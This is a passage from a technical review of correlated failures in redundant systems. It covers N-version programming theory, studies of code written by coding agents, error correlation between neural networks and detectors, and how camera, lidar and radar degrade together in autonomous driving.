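Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that a randomly chosen program fails on each of these with probability θ = 0.1, and that no program ever fails on the rest. An average program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. But they can fail together only on the difficult inputs, and on each of those the probability that both fail is 0.1² = 0.01. The true joint probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times higher, and the correlation between their failures, ρ, is about 0.1. This correlation arises even though neither team copied from the other and nine out of ten programs handle any given difficult input correctly.

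The formula gives an average over all the pairs that a developer might have obtained, so the model can still be correct even if one particular pair never fails together. But the developer can't tell from the development process whether they have such a pair.

Eckhardt and Lee also give a hypothetical example with larger votes, in which an average program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the target failure probability for the voted system is below 10⁻⁹. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but their model requires 17. On inputs where θ is above one half, most programs are wrong, so adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. An error in the specification can push θ to 1 on the inputs it affects, because every team that follows the specification will get them wrong.

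The derivation applies to anything a developer produces repeatedly for one task, whether or not a person writes the program. This includes neural networks trained separately on the same data.

### Different methods

The model assumes that both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

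P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair is then safer than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, 1% of inputs had θ = 0.1. Suppose this is true of each method, but the difficult inputs may differ between methods. The table gives the joint failure probability for different amounts of overlap.

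| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Both versions fail | Failure correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.099 |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.049 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.009 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.001 |

Independence requires the overlap in difficult inputs to be no greater than chance, here 1%. Methods that share a tenth of their difficult inputs produce ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts, but a tenth as many as two versions from the same method would.

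*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes "forcing" diversity, in which a project manager makes separate teams use different methods or tools instead of hoping that they will happen to differ. The theoretical case for this is that (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so a mixed pair of versions fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If the two methods are about equally good, mixing them can therefore only help. If A is much better than B, however, two A versions may be safer.

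Developing systems differently prevents shared failures only if it changes which inputs are difficult for each system. Using another programming language won't help a programmer who has misunderstood the geometry. Littlewood and colleagues describe a chain from differences in how people work, to differences between the programs, to differences in when the programs fail. A manager controls only the first, which protects the system only if it leads to the last.

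A developer is not justified in assuming a negative covariance just because one is possible. Even independence is impractical to establish by testing when failures must be very rare, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### Versions written by coding agents

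Producing many versions of a program used to be expensive, which limited both the use of N-version programming and research on it, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems with 23 language models between them to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

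Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. The gap is smaller than in 1986 largely because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for about three-quarters of the joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, 2.7 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

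Most of the failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is different when the points form an obtuse triangle. The published totals imply that about 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their explanation fits a smaller group of faults, where the text was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, but the circle mistake looks more like an error in geometry. Using different programming languages did little to prevent it. In 146 pairs, the programs were written in different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

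Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of problems. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then counted how often pairs of the remaining faulty solutions failed the same tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, about 72% did. Solutions from different models were less correlated than solutions from the same model, and the style of prompt made almost no difference.

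They list as a limitation that their calculation treats all tests as equally difficult under independence. On Eckhardt and Lee's account, unequal difficulty is what makes failures dependent, so a measure of dependence should include it. The study's separate figures for edge cases are useful because they show that correlation remains, and even increases, among inputs chosen for their difficulty.

Solutions that failed on different inputs often had the same fault. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, and 34 partly correct solutions to it showed 16 patterns of failure. Most of these solutions made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking how the values were arranged.

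Most of the twelve models were small or already dated in 2026, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current systems. The correlation is harder to attribute to weak models, because Ron and colleagues also found it in considerably newer ones.

### Whether voting is still worthwhile

Les Hatton, a software researcher, argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that developers should compare a system that votes among several versions with the best single program the same effort could produce. He thought several versions were likely to be the better choice for developers who could afford them, even though the versions did not fail independently.

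The 1986 experiment gives his argument some support. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, an average version failed with probability 0.0007, and an average three-version vote failed with probability 0.00004. Voting therefore reduced the failure probability about 17-fold, which is substantial, though the reduction would have been about 640-fold if the versions had failed independently.

The improvement may not be as large for better programs. Suppose that programs fail only on a fraction *s* of inputs, and that each program fails on these independently with probability *t*. One program then fails with probability *st* and two fail together with probability *st*², so the second program reduces failures by a factor of 1/*t*, whatever the value of *s*. If testing removes the faults that only one team would make and leaves the common ones, *t* may rise, making the second program less useful.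 Knight and Leveson thought that common faults might be more likely to survive testing.

Ron and colleagues follow Hatton's reasoning and conclude that voting among coding agents' programs is worthwhile. They evaluated all 17,296 sets of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 11,844 sets had no failures.

These averages overstate how much voting helped. In 10,296 of the sets without failures, at least two of the three programs had never failed, so the vote was bound to be right. The average for single programs is high mainly because one of them failed 10,469 times. A developer who doesn't know which program is bad gains from outvoting it, but voting protects much less against the circle mistake. About 38% of the programs failed on those 419 inputs, so two of them often formed the majority. Sets of five would still fail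 about 111 times on average.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting was less reliable than using one good version. The average solution solved its problem completely 88% of the time, compared with 90% for voting among three solutions and 91% for voting among five. These gains are less than half of what independence would have allowed. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, but the better model in that pair reached 98% alone.

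Separate development can also make each version worse. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because using it would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers find errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, but their certification did not rely on it.

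## Do separately trained neural networks make the same mistakes?

If some inputs are harder than others, Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that two networks trained separately for the same task will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The model doesn't predict how much more often, so researchers have to measure that.

### Measuring shared errors

An obvious measure is how often two networks are both right or both wrong. Networks with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ whose errors are independent agree in this sense with probability

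*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.1, for two equally accurate networks.

| Accuracy of each network | Agreement if ρ = 0 | Agreement if ρ = 0.1 | Increase in joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 1.1-fold |
| 90% | 82% | 83.8% | 1.9-fold |
| 95% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 2.9-fold |
| 99% | 98.02% | 98.22% | 11-fold |
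| 99.9% | 99.80% | 99.82% | 101-fold |

Two accurate networks agree on nearly everything because both are nearly always right. If each is 99.9% accurate, making joint failures 100 times as common as they would be under independence raises agreement by only 0.02 percentage points. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes the same point, that overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the observed agreement *c*_obs, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

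κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)

Two networks that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 91%, their agreement is nine points above chance out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.5. For equally accurate networks, κ equals the failure correlation ρ.

When the accuracies differ, κ is closer to zero than ρ and can be misleading. Two totally dependent channels, one failing once in 100,000 trials and the other once in 1,000, have a ρ of about 0.1 but a κ of only 0.02. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes the same effect in comparisons with people, where a model's error consistency with them necessarily approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

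Research on N-version systems uses two other measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that every version gets right. With two versions, one minus the coverage is the probability that both fail.

### Small networks on simple images

Gottschalk and colleagues ran an early direct test in 2021. They trained pairs of image classifiers on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The networks in each pair had either the same or different training images, architecture, and initialiser (the rule for setting the random starting weights). The table shows averages over ten runs.

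| What differed within the pair | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture and initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Only the training data made a noticeable difference. The test of architecture was mild because the second design differed from the first only in having three convolutional layers instead of two. A statistical test rejected independence in every configuration.

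Training on separate data lowered the correlation but not the number of joint failures. If the networks in a pair were about equally accurate, the figures imply that both failed on about 6.5% of EMNIST images, whether or not they had trained on the same data. On CIFAR10, the share of joint failures rose from about 22% to 26% with separate data. The individual networks were less accurate when trained on separate data, which cancelled or outweighed the benefit of the lower correlation.

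It isn't clear why the networks trained on separate data became less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues say they gave every network half of the training images to keep the comparison fair, and a network's accuracy can't depend on what a separately trained partner has seen. If the networks with separate data actually had fewer images each, part of the fall in correlation may be due to weaker networks making more mistakes of their own.

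The researchers also checked whether image difficulty explained the correlation. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how evenly the two networks spread their probability over the possible answers, a rough measure of their uncertainty. In the least certain group, pairs that differed in all three respects still had correlations of 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR10. In the most certain group, the correlation was about 1. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too, so their confidence levels did not help detect these joint failures.

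Giving each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation much further. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with 3D-MNIST, which represents handwritten digits as three-dimensional point clouds. Each of five networks saw a flattened image of the digit from a different angle. The average correlation between two networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same EMNIST image. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the 3D-MNIST networks were much less accurate, at 70% to 82%.

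Even at that correlation, all five networks failed together on about 3% of the digits. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives about 0.09%, roughly 30 times less.

These were very small networks on toy tasks, and they failed on between a tenth and a third of their inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that they don't apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar. (They also tried training losses that penalise shared errors, which lowered the correlation but made the networks less accurate.)

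### Object detectors in a driving simulator

Detecting objects on a road is harder, because one image may contain many objects and a detector can find some and miss others. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore calculate coverage and certainty per object and average the results over all images. They count both missed objects and false detections as errors.

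The two measures limit what any voting rule can achieve:

certainty ≤ reliability of the voted system ≤ coverage

The upper limit holds because a vote can't correct an error that every version makes, and the lower limit holds because a vote keeps every correct detection on which all versions agree.

Nagao and Machida collected 2,000 images from each of five simulated cameras on a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran one detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from all five cameras, then ran five different detectors on the central camera's images. With YOLOv8n on the central camera alone, coverage and certainty were both 0.806. With five cameras, coverage rose to 0.903 and certainty fell to 0.687. With five detectors, coverage was 0.956 and certainty was 0.628. Errors common to all versions therefore fell from 19.4% to 9.7% with more cameras and to 4.4% with more detectors.

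Coverage and certainty also give a rough failure correlation for any pair of versions, if we assume both err equally often. One minus coverage is the share of objects that both get wrong, and one minus certainty is the share that at least one gets wrong. The average error rate is half the sum of these two shares.

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 23.3% | 0.75 |
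| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 0.20 |

Two detectors from the YOLO family were almost as dependent as one detector using two neighbouring cameras. FCOS and SSD, whose designs differ more, had the lowest correlation of the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested. Architecture mattered far more here than in the 2021 experiments, where the designs differed by a single layer. But even a correlation of 0.20 limits the gain from a second channel to about fivefold.

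High coverage is also hard to turn into a good result, because a voting rule can't identify which version is right. Accepting every detection keeps all the false ones. Nagao and Machida scored the voted outputs by mean average precision (mAP), which penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. Five detectors together scored 0.563 when every detection was accepted and 0.559 when a majority had to agree. RetinaNet, one of the five, scored 0.588 alone. A majority vote among four detectors scored slightly higher than RetinaNet, at 0.609.

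Adding cameras made the output worse, lowering the score from 0.522 with one camera to between 0.308 and 0.387 with five, depending on the voting rule. This was partly because the researchers scored every camera against the objects as the central camera saw them, which put the outer cameras at a disadvantage.

All the images came from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida leave validation on real photographs to future work.

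### Real driving data

The most direct measurement on real roads comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera network and a lidar network separately on recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset and checked which of them, if either, found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both networks found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera network found 8.6%, only the lidar network found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The table gives the miss rates calculated from these counts, overall and by distance from the car.

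| Distance | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because both networks miss distant objects more often. It can't explain all of it, since the misses are also correlated within each distance band. Within 10 metres, adding the lidar network cut the camera network's misses by a factor of 3.6, whereas independent misses would have given a factor of 6.4.

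These miss rates are far too high for a self-driving car, partly because the count includes distant and largely hidden objects and misses that last only one video frame. The proportions also change with the choice of detectors, and the study did not separate the results by weather or lighting. But it does show that two networks' misses remain dependent when the networks differ in both sensor and architecture.

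Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for two networks that use the same camera on real roads. Several studies report that different detectors have the same weaknesses, but this does not prove that they fail on the same inputs. Two detectors could each miss half of all cyclists without ever missing the same one.

### Where the shared errors come from

Some objects are hard for any detector to detect. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that both camera and lidar detectors did better on pedestrians who were more fully visible. If a parked van hides part of a pedestrian from both sensors, training the detectors differently cannot recover the missing data.

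Other shared errors probably come from the training data. Many research detectors learn from the same few public datasets, so they share the gaps in those datasets. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that two detectors rarely reported small pedestrians and attributed this to the shortage of small objects in their training data. Gottschalk and colleagues split one dataset in two, so their networks learned from different images collected in the same way, which may be why the correlation stayed so high.

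Rare classes are an extreme case. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, tested a lidar detector, a camera detector and a detector that fuses both sensors. In daylight, the lidar and fusion detectors each scored 0.95 on cars and 0.37 on buses, and the camera detector scored 0.60 on cars and 0.18 on buses. A shortage of buses in the training data could produce this pattern, though buses may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

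Two networks that train on the same wrong labels may learn the same mistake, and people do make mistakes when they label images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports objects missing from the original labels of several widely used datasets, and *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found 85 false pedestrian labels in KITTI, a driving dataset.

Wrong labels in the test data distort measurements of how often networks fail together. If a label marks a pedestrian where there is only a post, two networks that correctly ignore the post both appear to fail. With one such label per 1,000 objects, two perfect networks would each appear to fail on one object in 1,000, and their apparent failures would have a correlation of 1. Missing labels have the opposite effect, because nobody counts the joint failure when both networks overlook an unlabelled pedestrian. Label quality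 therefore limits how small a correlation anyone can measure.

Separately developed networks may also start from the same weights, because developers often take a foundation model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it on their own examples. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) fine-tuned several foundation models on different datasets and found that error rates rose and fell in similar ways as the foundation model changed. This suggests that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, but similar error rates alone don't show that they fail on the same inputs.

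Finally, networks may learn the same shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not define it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared pedestrian detectors and found that all of them missed people with aligned legs more often than people with their legs apart. Perhaps the detectors had learned to rely on the gap between the legs. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together, so the weakness could matter in practice. The detectors also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the data, so rarity doesn't explain every such pattern.

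### More capable models

Better networks make fewer mistakes, but research on language models suggests that the remaining mistakes overlap more between networks.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They adapted error consistency to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives to each answer. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance agreement.

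Goel and colleagues don't think question difficulty explains this trend. Accurate models mostly get hard questions wrong, but the researchers found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on one collection of results and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. The errors of accurate models were again more correlated, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

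This evidence may not carry over to driving. Language models learn from large amounts of overlapping text, whereas car makers collect much of their data privately and can give each channel a different sensor. The models in the study by Goel and colleagues also date from early 2025 or before. But if driving networks' errors do become more correlated as the networks become more accurate, this matters for a safety argument, because a correlation measured between two early networks would be too low for their successors. A developer would have to measure it again after each major update, with fewer failures to estimate it from.

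## When do cameras, radar and lidar fail together?

The camera and lidar networks that Cao and colleagues compared missed many of the same objects, with a failure correlation of 0.40. This is partly because the signals that cameras, radar and lidar pick up, though different, travel through the same air and come back from the same objects.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light. A network can use these to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it has to estimate how far away they are. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) notes that cameras perform poorly in low light and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

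A lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. It works in the dark, but water droplets and dust scatter the pulses. Engineers can't simply use a stronger laser, because most lidars already operate near the eye-safety limit, according to *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019).

A radar sends out radio waves to measure an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car, but it shows the object's outline only roughly. Echoes that bounce off walls or barriers can also create "ghost" objects, a fault listed in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

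How much these weaknesses overlap depends largely on wavelength. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while cameras and most lidars use light with a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Fog droplets are much larger than the light's wavelength but much smaller than the radar's, so fog scatters light strongly and barely affects radar. Raindrops are big enough to affect all three sensors. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which rain weakens a radar signal slightly more than a lidar signal.

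Distance also affects every sensor. In the same model, the power returned to a radar or lidar falls with the fourth power of the distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. The object covers a quarter as many pixels in a camera image.

### Weather, dirt and difficult objects

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) tested all three sensors together by driving a white car towards them through artificial fog and rain in a hall. Weihmayr and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy up to 44 metres from a lidar and a radar in the same facility. *SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) covers road spray with labelled recordings of a car following another vehicle across a wet airfield at 50 to 130 km/h. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) cites earlier tests in which spray disturbed radar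 less than lidar.

Two other studies altered recordings from the nuScenes dataset. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) blurred parts of the camera images in patterns taken from dirty lenses. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) simulated snow, fog and motion blur. The table combines these results. Entries marked "expected" are inferred from a physical mechanism or from how networks learn, not measured.

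| Condition or object | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Detector often missed a car that no lamps lit up (Sezgin) | Expected: little effect | Expected: little effect |
| Low sun | Glare, some of it off the wet road, hid the vehicle ahead (Piroli) | Expected: some noise if the sun shines into the receiver | Expected: no effect |
| Fog | Detector had low confidence except at short range (Sezgin) | Ground returns fell from about 14,000 to 2,000 (Sezgin) | Slightly fewer returns from the car (Sezgin) |
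| Heavy rain | Less sharp images (Sezgin) | Ground returns fell to about 8,000 (Sezgin) | Fewest returns from the car, and false ones from drops up to 11 m away (Sezgin) |
| Road spray | Water and wipers sometimes hid the vehicle ahead (Piroli) | Fewer points on the vehicle ahead at higher speeds (Piroli) | Less attenuation and clutter than lidar (*A Benchmark for Spray*) |
| Snow (simulated) | A fused detector's mAP fell from 68.5 to 63.0 (Ding) | The same detector's mAP fell to 64.8 (Ding) | Expected: wet snow on the cover weakens the signal |
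| Dirt on the housing | A camera detector's mAP fell from 35.6 to 20.9 (Kumar) | Expected: dirt blocks some of the beams | Expected: dirt weakens the signal |
| Low reflectivity | Expected: little contrast at night | Expected: dark surfaces absorb the pulse | Expected: depends on material and shape, not colour |
| Unusual shape | Expected: network may not recognise it | Expected: network may not recognise it | Expected: sloping surfaces deflect the waves |
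| Small height | Expected: covers few pixels | Fewer points on the dummy's lower body at close range (Weihmayr) | Expected: hard to separate from the road |
| Occlusion | Detectors did worse on partly hidden pedestrians | Detectors did worse on partly hidden pedestrians | Expected: weaker echoes, though some pass under vehicles |

(The occlusion results come from *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*.)

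Fog, spray and snow degrade the camera and lidar together. The spray added to BMW's example earlier was hypothetical, but Piroli and colleagues recorded the same mechanism on a real track. Dirt can reach all three sensors at once, such as when a lorry throws slush over the front of the car. Conditions also combine. For example, spray and glare may affect a camera at the same time when the sun comes out after rain.

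Fog is a particular problem for a two-out-of-three vote. If it keeps the camera and the lidar from detecting an obstacle, the radar may still detect it, but the other two sensors outvote the radar. A car that brakes when any one sensor reports an obstacle would act on the radar's detection, but it would also have more false alarms.

Most of these measurements describe the signal, not how often a complete channel misses an obstacle. The fog in the hall was also extreme, with visibility of about 8 metres in the tests by Sezgin and colleagues. The results are therefore better evidence of which sensors degrade together than of how often they would fail on a road.

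### Independent in each kind of weather, correlated overall

Even if fog doesn't make two sensors miss the same obstacle at the same moment, it can make their failures correlated. Suppose that 1% of a car's encounters with obstacles happen in fog. The camera and lidar channels each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 10% in fog, while the radar channel misses 0.1% in both. Suppose also that, within each kind of weather, the channels fail independently. (All these figures are hypothetical.)

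| | Clear weather | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Camera misses | 0.1% | 10% | 0.199% |
| Lidar misses | 0.1% | 10% | 0.199% |
| Radar misses | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Camera and lidar both miss | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.0101% |
| Camera and radar both miss | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

Multiplying the camera's overall miss rate by the lidar's gives a predicted joint miss rate of 0.0004% of obstacles. The true rate is about 25 times higher, and the failure correlation ρ is about 0.05. Nearly all the joint misses happen in fog.

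Littlewood and Miller's formula applies here too, with the weather in place of the difficulty of an input. The covariance between the camera's and the lidar's miss rates is positive because both rise in fog. The covariance between the camera's and the radar's is zero because the radar's miss rate doesn't change with the weather. Multiplying the overall miss rates of the camera and the radar therefore gives the correct probability that both miss.

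The developer could instead multiply the miss rates within each kind of weather and then average the results. This works only if the categories are fine enough. Suppose half the fog is thin and half is dense, and the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of obstacles in thin fog and 19% in dense fog. Each sensor's average miss rate in fog is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives a 1% probability that both miss an obstacle. The actual probability is 1.8%, even if their misses are independent within each density of fog. Cao and colleagues' data show the same difficulty with distance, since the two networks' misses remained correlated within every distance band.

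In the first version of the example, keeping the car off the road in fog would remove only 1% of the encounters but about 99% of the joint misses by the camera and the lidar. The car would have to detect the fog in time, however.

### Sensors that measure different things

Redundancy requires each channel to be able to do the whole task, and sensors that measure different properties often can't replace one another.

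| What the car needs to know | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Estimates it | Measures it | Measures it |
| Speed towards or away from the car | Estimates it from successive images | Usually estimates it from successive scans | Measures it |
| Type of object | Usually | Sometimes, from the shape | Rarely |
| Colour of a traffic light | Yes | No | No |

*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors whose information overlaps only partly. The overlap also changes with conditions. For example, a camera and a lidar that both locate a pedestrian on a clear day may both lose the pedestrian in fog.

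Whether a car has redundancy therefore depends on the requirement. Suppose it must give way to pedestrians waiting at a crossing, but not to the posts beside them. A radar that detects a stationary object 30 metres away can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, so it can't compensate when the camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. The car has only one channel for this requirement.

A radar can provide the position and speed of a stationary obstacle in the lane, but these may not be enough to decide whether to brake. Weast gives the example of a radar confused by a large metal plate on the road. To avoid braking for such plates, a designer may require the camera to confirm radar detections. The two sensors then form a single channel, because a camera failure alone can stop the car from braking.

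Cassel and colleagues propose making each sensor responsible for part of the information, and discuss contracts that adapt to the conditions. A lidar's contract might, for example, guarantee a long detection range in dry air and a much shorter one in fog. The car would have to drive more slowly in fog or rely on another sensor for distant objects.

### Fused detectors with degraded sensors

Many recent detectors combine data from the sensors inside one network. BEVFusion, a widely used example, converts camera and lidar data into features on a shared overhead map and detects objects from it. Ding and colleagues tested it with heavy simulated corruption of one sensor and of both. Its mean average precision (mAP) on clean data was 68.5 out of 100, and the table shows how many points it lost under corruption.

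| Simulated condition | Only lidar degraded | Only camera degraded | Sum of these drops | Both degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In all three conditions, degrading both sensors lowered the mAP by more than the sum of the drops from degrading each one alone. When only one sensor is degraded, the network can still rely on the other. A developer who tests the sensors one at a time would therefore underestimate the effect of real fog, which degrades both. The mAP doesn't show which objects the network missed, so we can't calculate a failure correlation from these figures.

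The effect of snow also depends on the network's design. FUTR3D, another fused detector in the same tests, scored 67.4 on clean data, almost as much as BEVFusion. With snow on both sensors, it scored 32.5, compared with 56.4 for BEVFusion. Snow in the camera images alone cut FUTR3D's score to 43.4, which accounts for most of its drop from the clean score.

Kumar and colleagues found that BEVFusion depends more on lidar than on cameras. Dirty camera lenses reduced its score from 68.5 to 65.7, whereas removing 90% of the lidar points reduced it to 50.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing 90% of the points is a severe test. With 60% removed, the score was 64.0. They did not test BEVFusion with both sensors degraded at the same time.

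### One network or several

Engineers call a design early fusion when one network reads all the sensors, and late fusion when each sensor has its own detector and the car combines their outputs. (Some reserve "early" for networks that merge the raw data, and call designs like BEVFusion intermediate fusion.)

Early fusion can make a system depend so heavily on one sensor that a working second sensor barely helps. When Ding and colleagues reduced the lidar from 32 beams to one and left all six cameras working, BEVFusion's score fell to 11.3. Kumar and colleagues report 35.6 for a camera-only version of BEVFusion on the same dataset, so the fused network did much worse than one using cameras alone. It had probably learned to rely on the lidar for positions because the lidar always worked during training. Ding and colleagues' own network, designed to tolerate degraded sensors, scored 22.8 in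 the same test. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) proposes an added module to address this problem.

With late fusion, the car can compare the detectors' outputs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) did this with Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar each had their own obstacle detector, and a further module combined the results. The paper compared each of the six pairs of these four outputs for missed, misplaced and misclassified objects, which made 18 tests. If the lidar and radar report an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the camera is probably wrong. But the tests can't reveal an obstacle that all the detectors miss.

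Possenti and colleagues note that a fused detector can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault. Weast writes that combining the sensors into a single channel leaves overlapping fields of view but "no independence".

Late fusion can also make detection less accurate, because a few lidar points and a faint shape in the image may together indicate a pedestrian even if neither would be enough for a separate detector. On clean data, BEVFusion scored 68.5 with both sensors, compared with 64.7 with lidar alone and 35.6 with camera alone. A developer who wants to argue from redundancy may therefore have to accept less accurate detection in good conditions, or run a fused network alongside the separate channels.

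### The case for complementary sensors

Many engineers think that well-chosen sensors largely compensate for each other's failures. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera, a lidar and a radar on this principle to detect objects in bad weather.

The best evidence concerns radar. In the tests by Sezgin and colleagues, the radar returned many points from the approaching car in every kind of weather, including the fog that degraded the camera and lidar most. Weihmayr and colleagues also found that fog affected their radar far less than their lidar. If a radar channel's miss rate stays constant in fog, as in the numerical example, fog adds no correlation between the radar channel's misses and a camera channel's misses.

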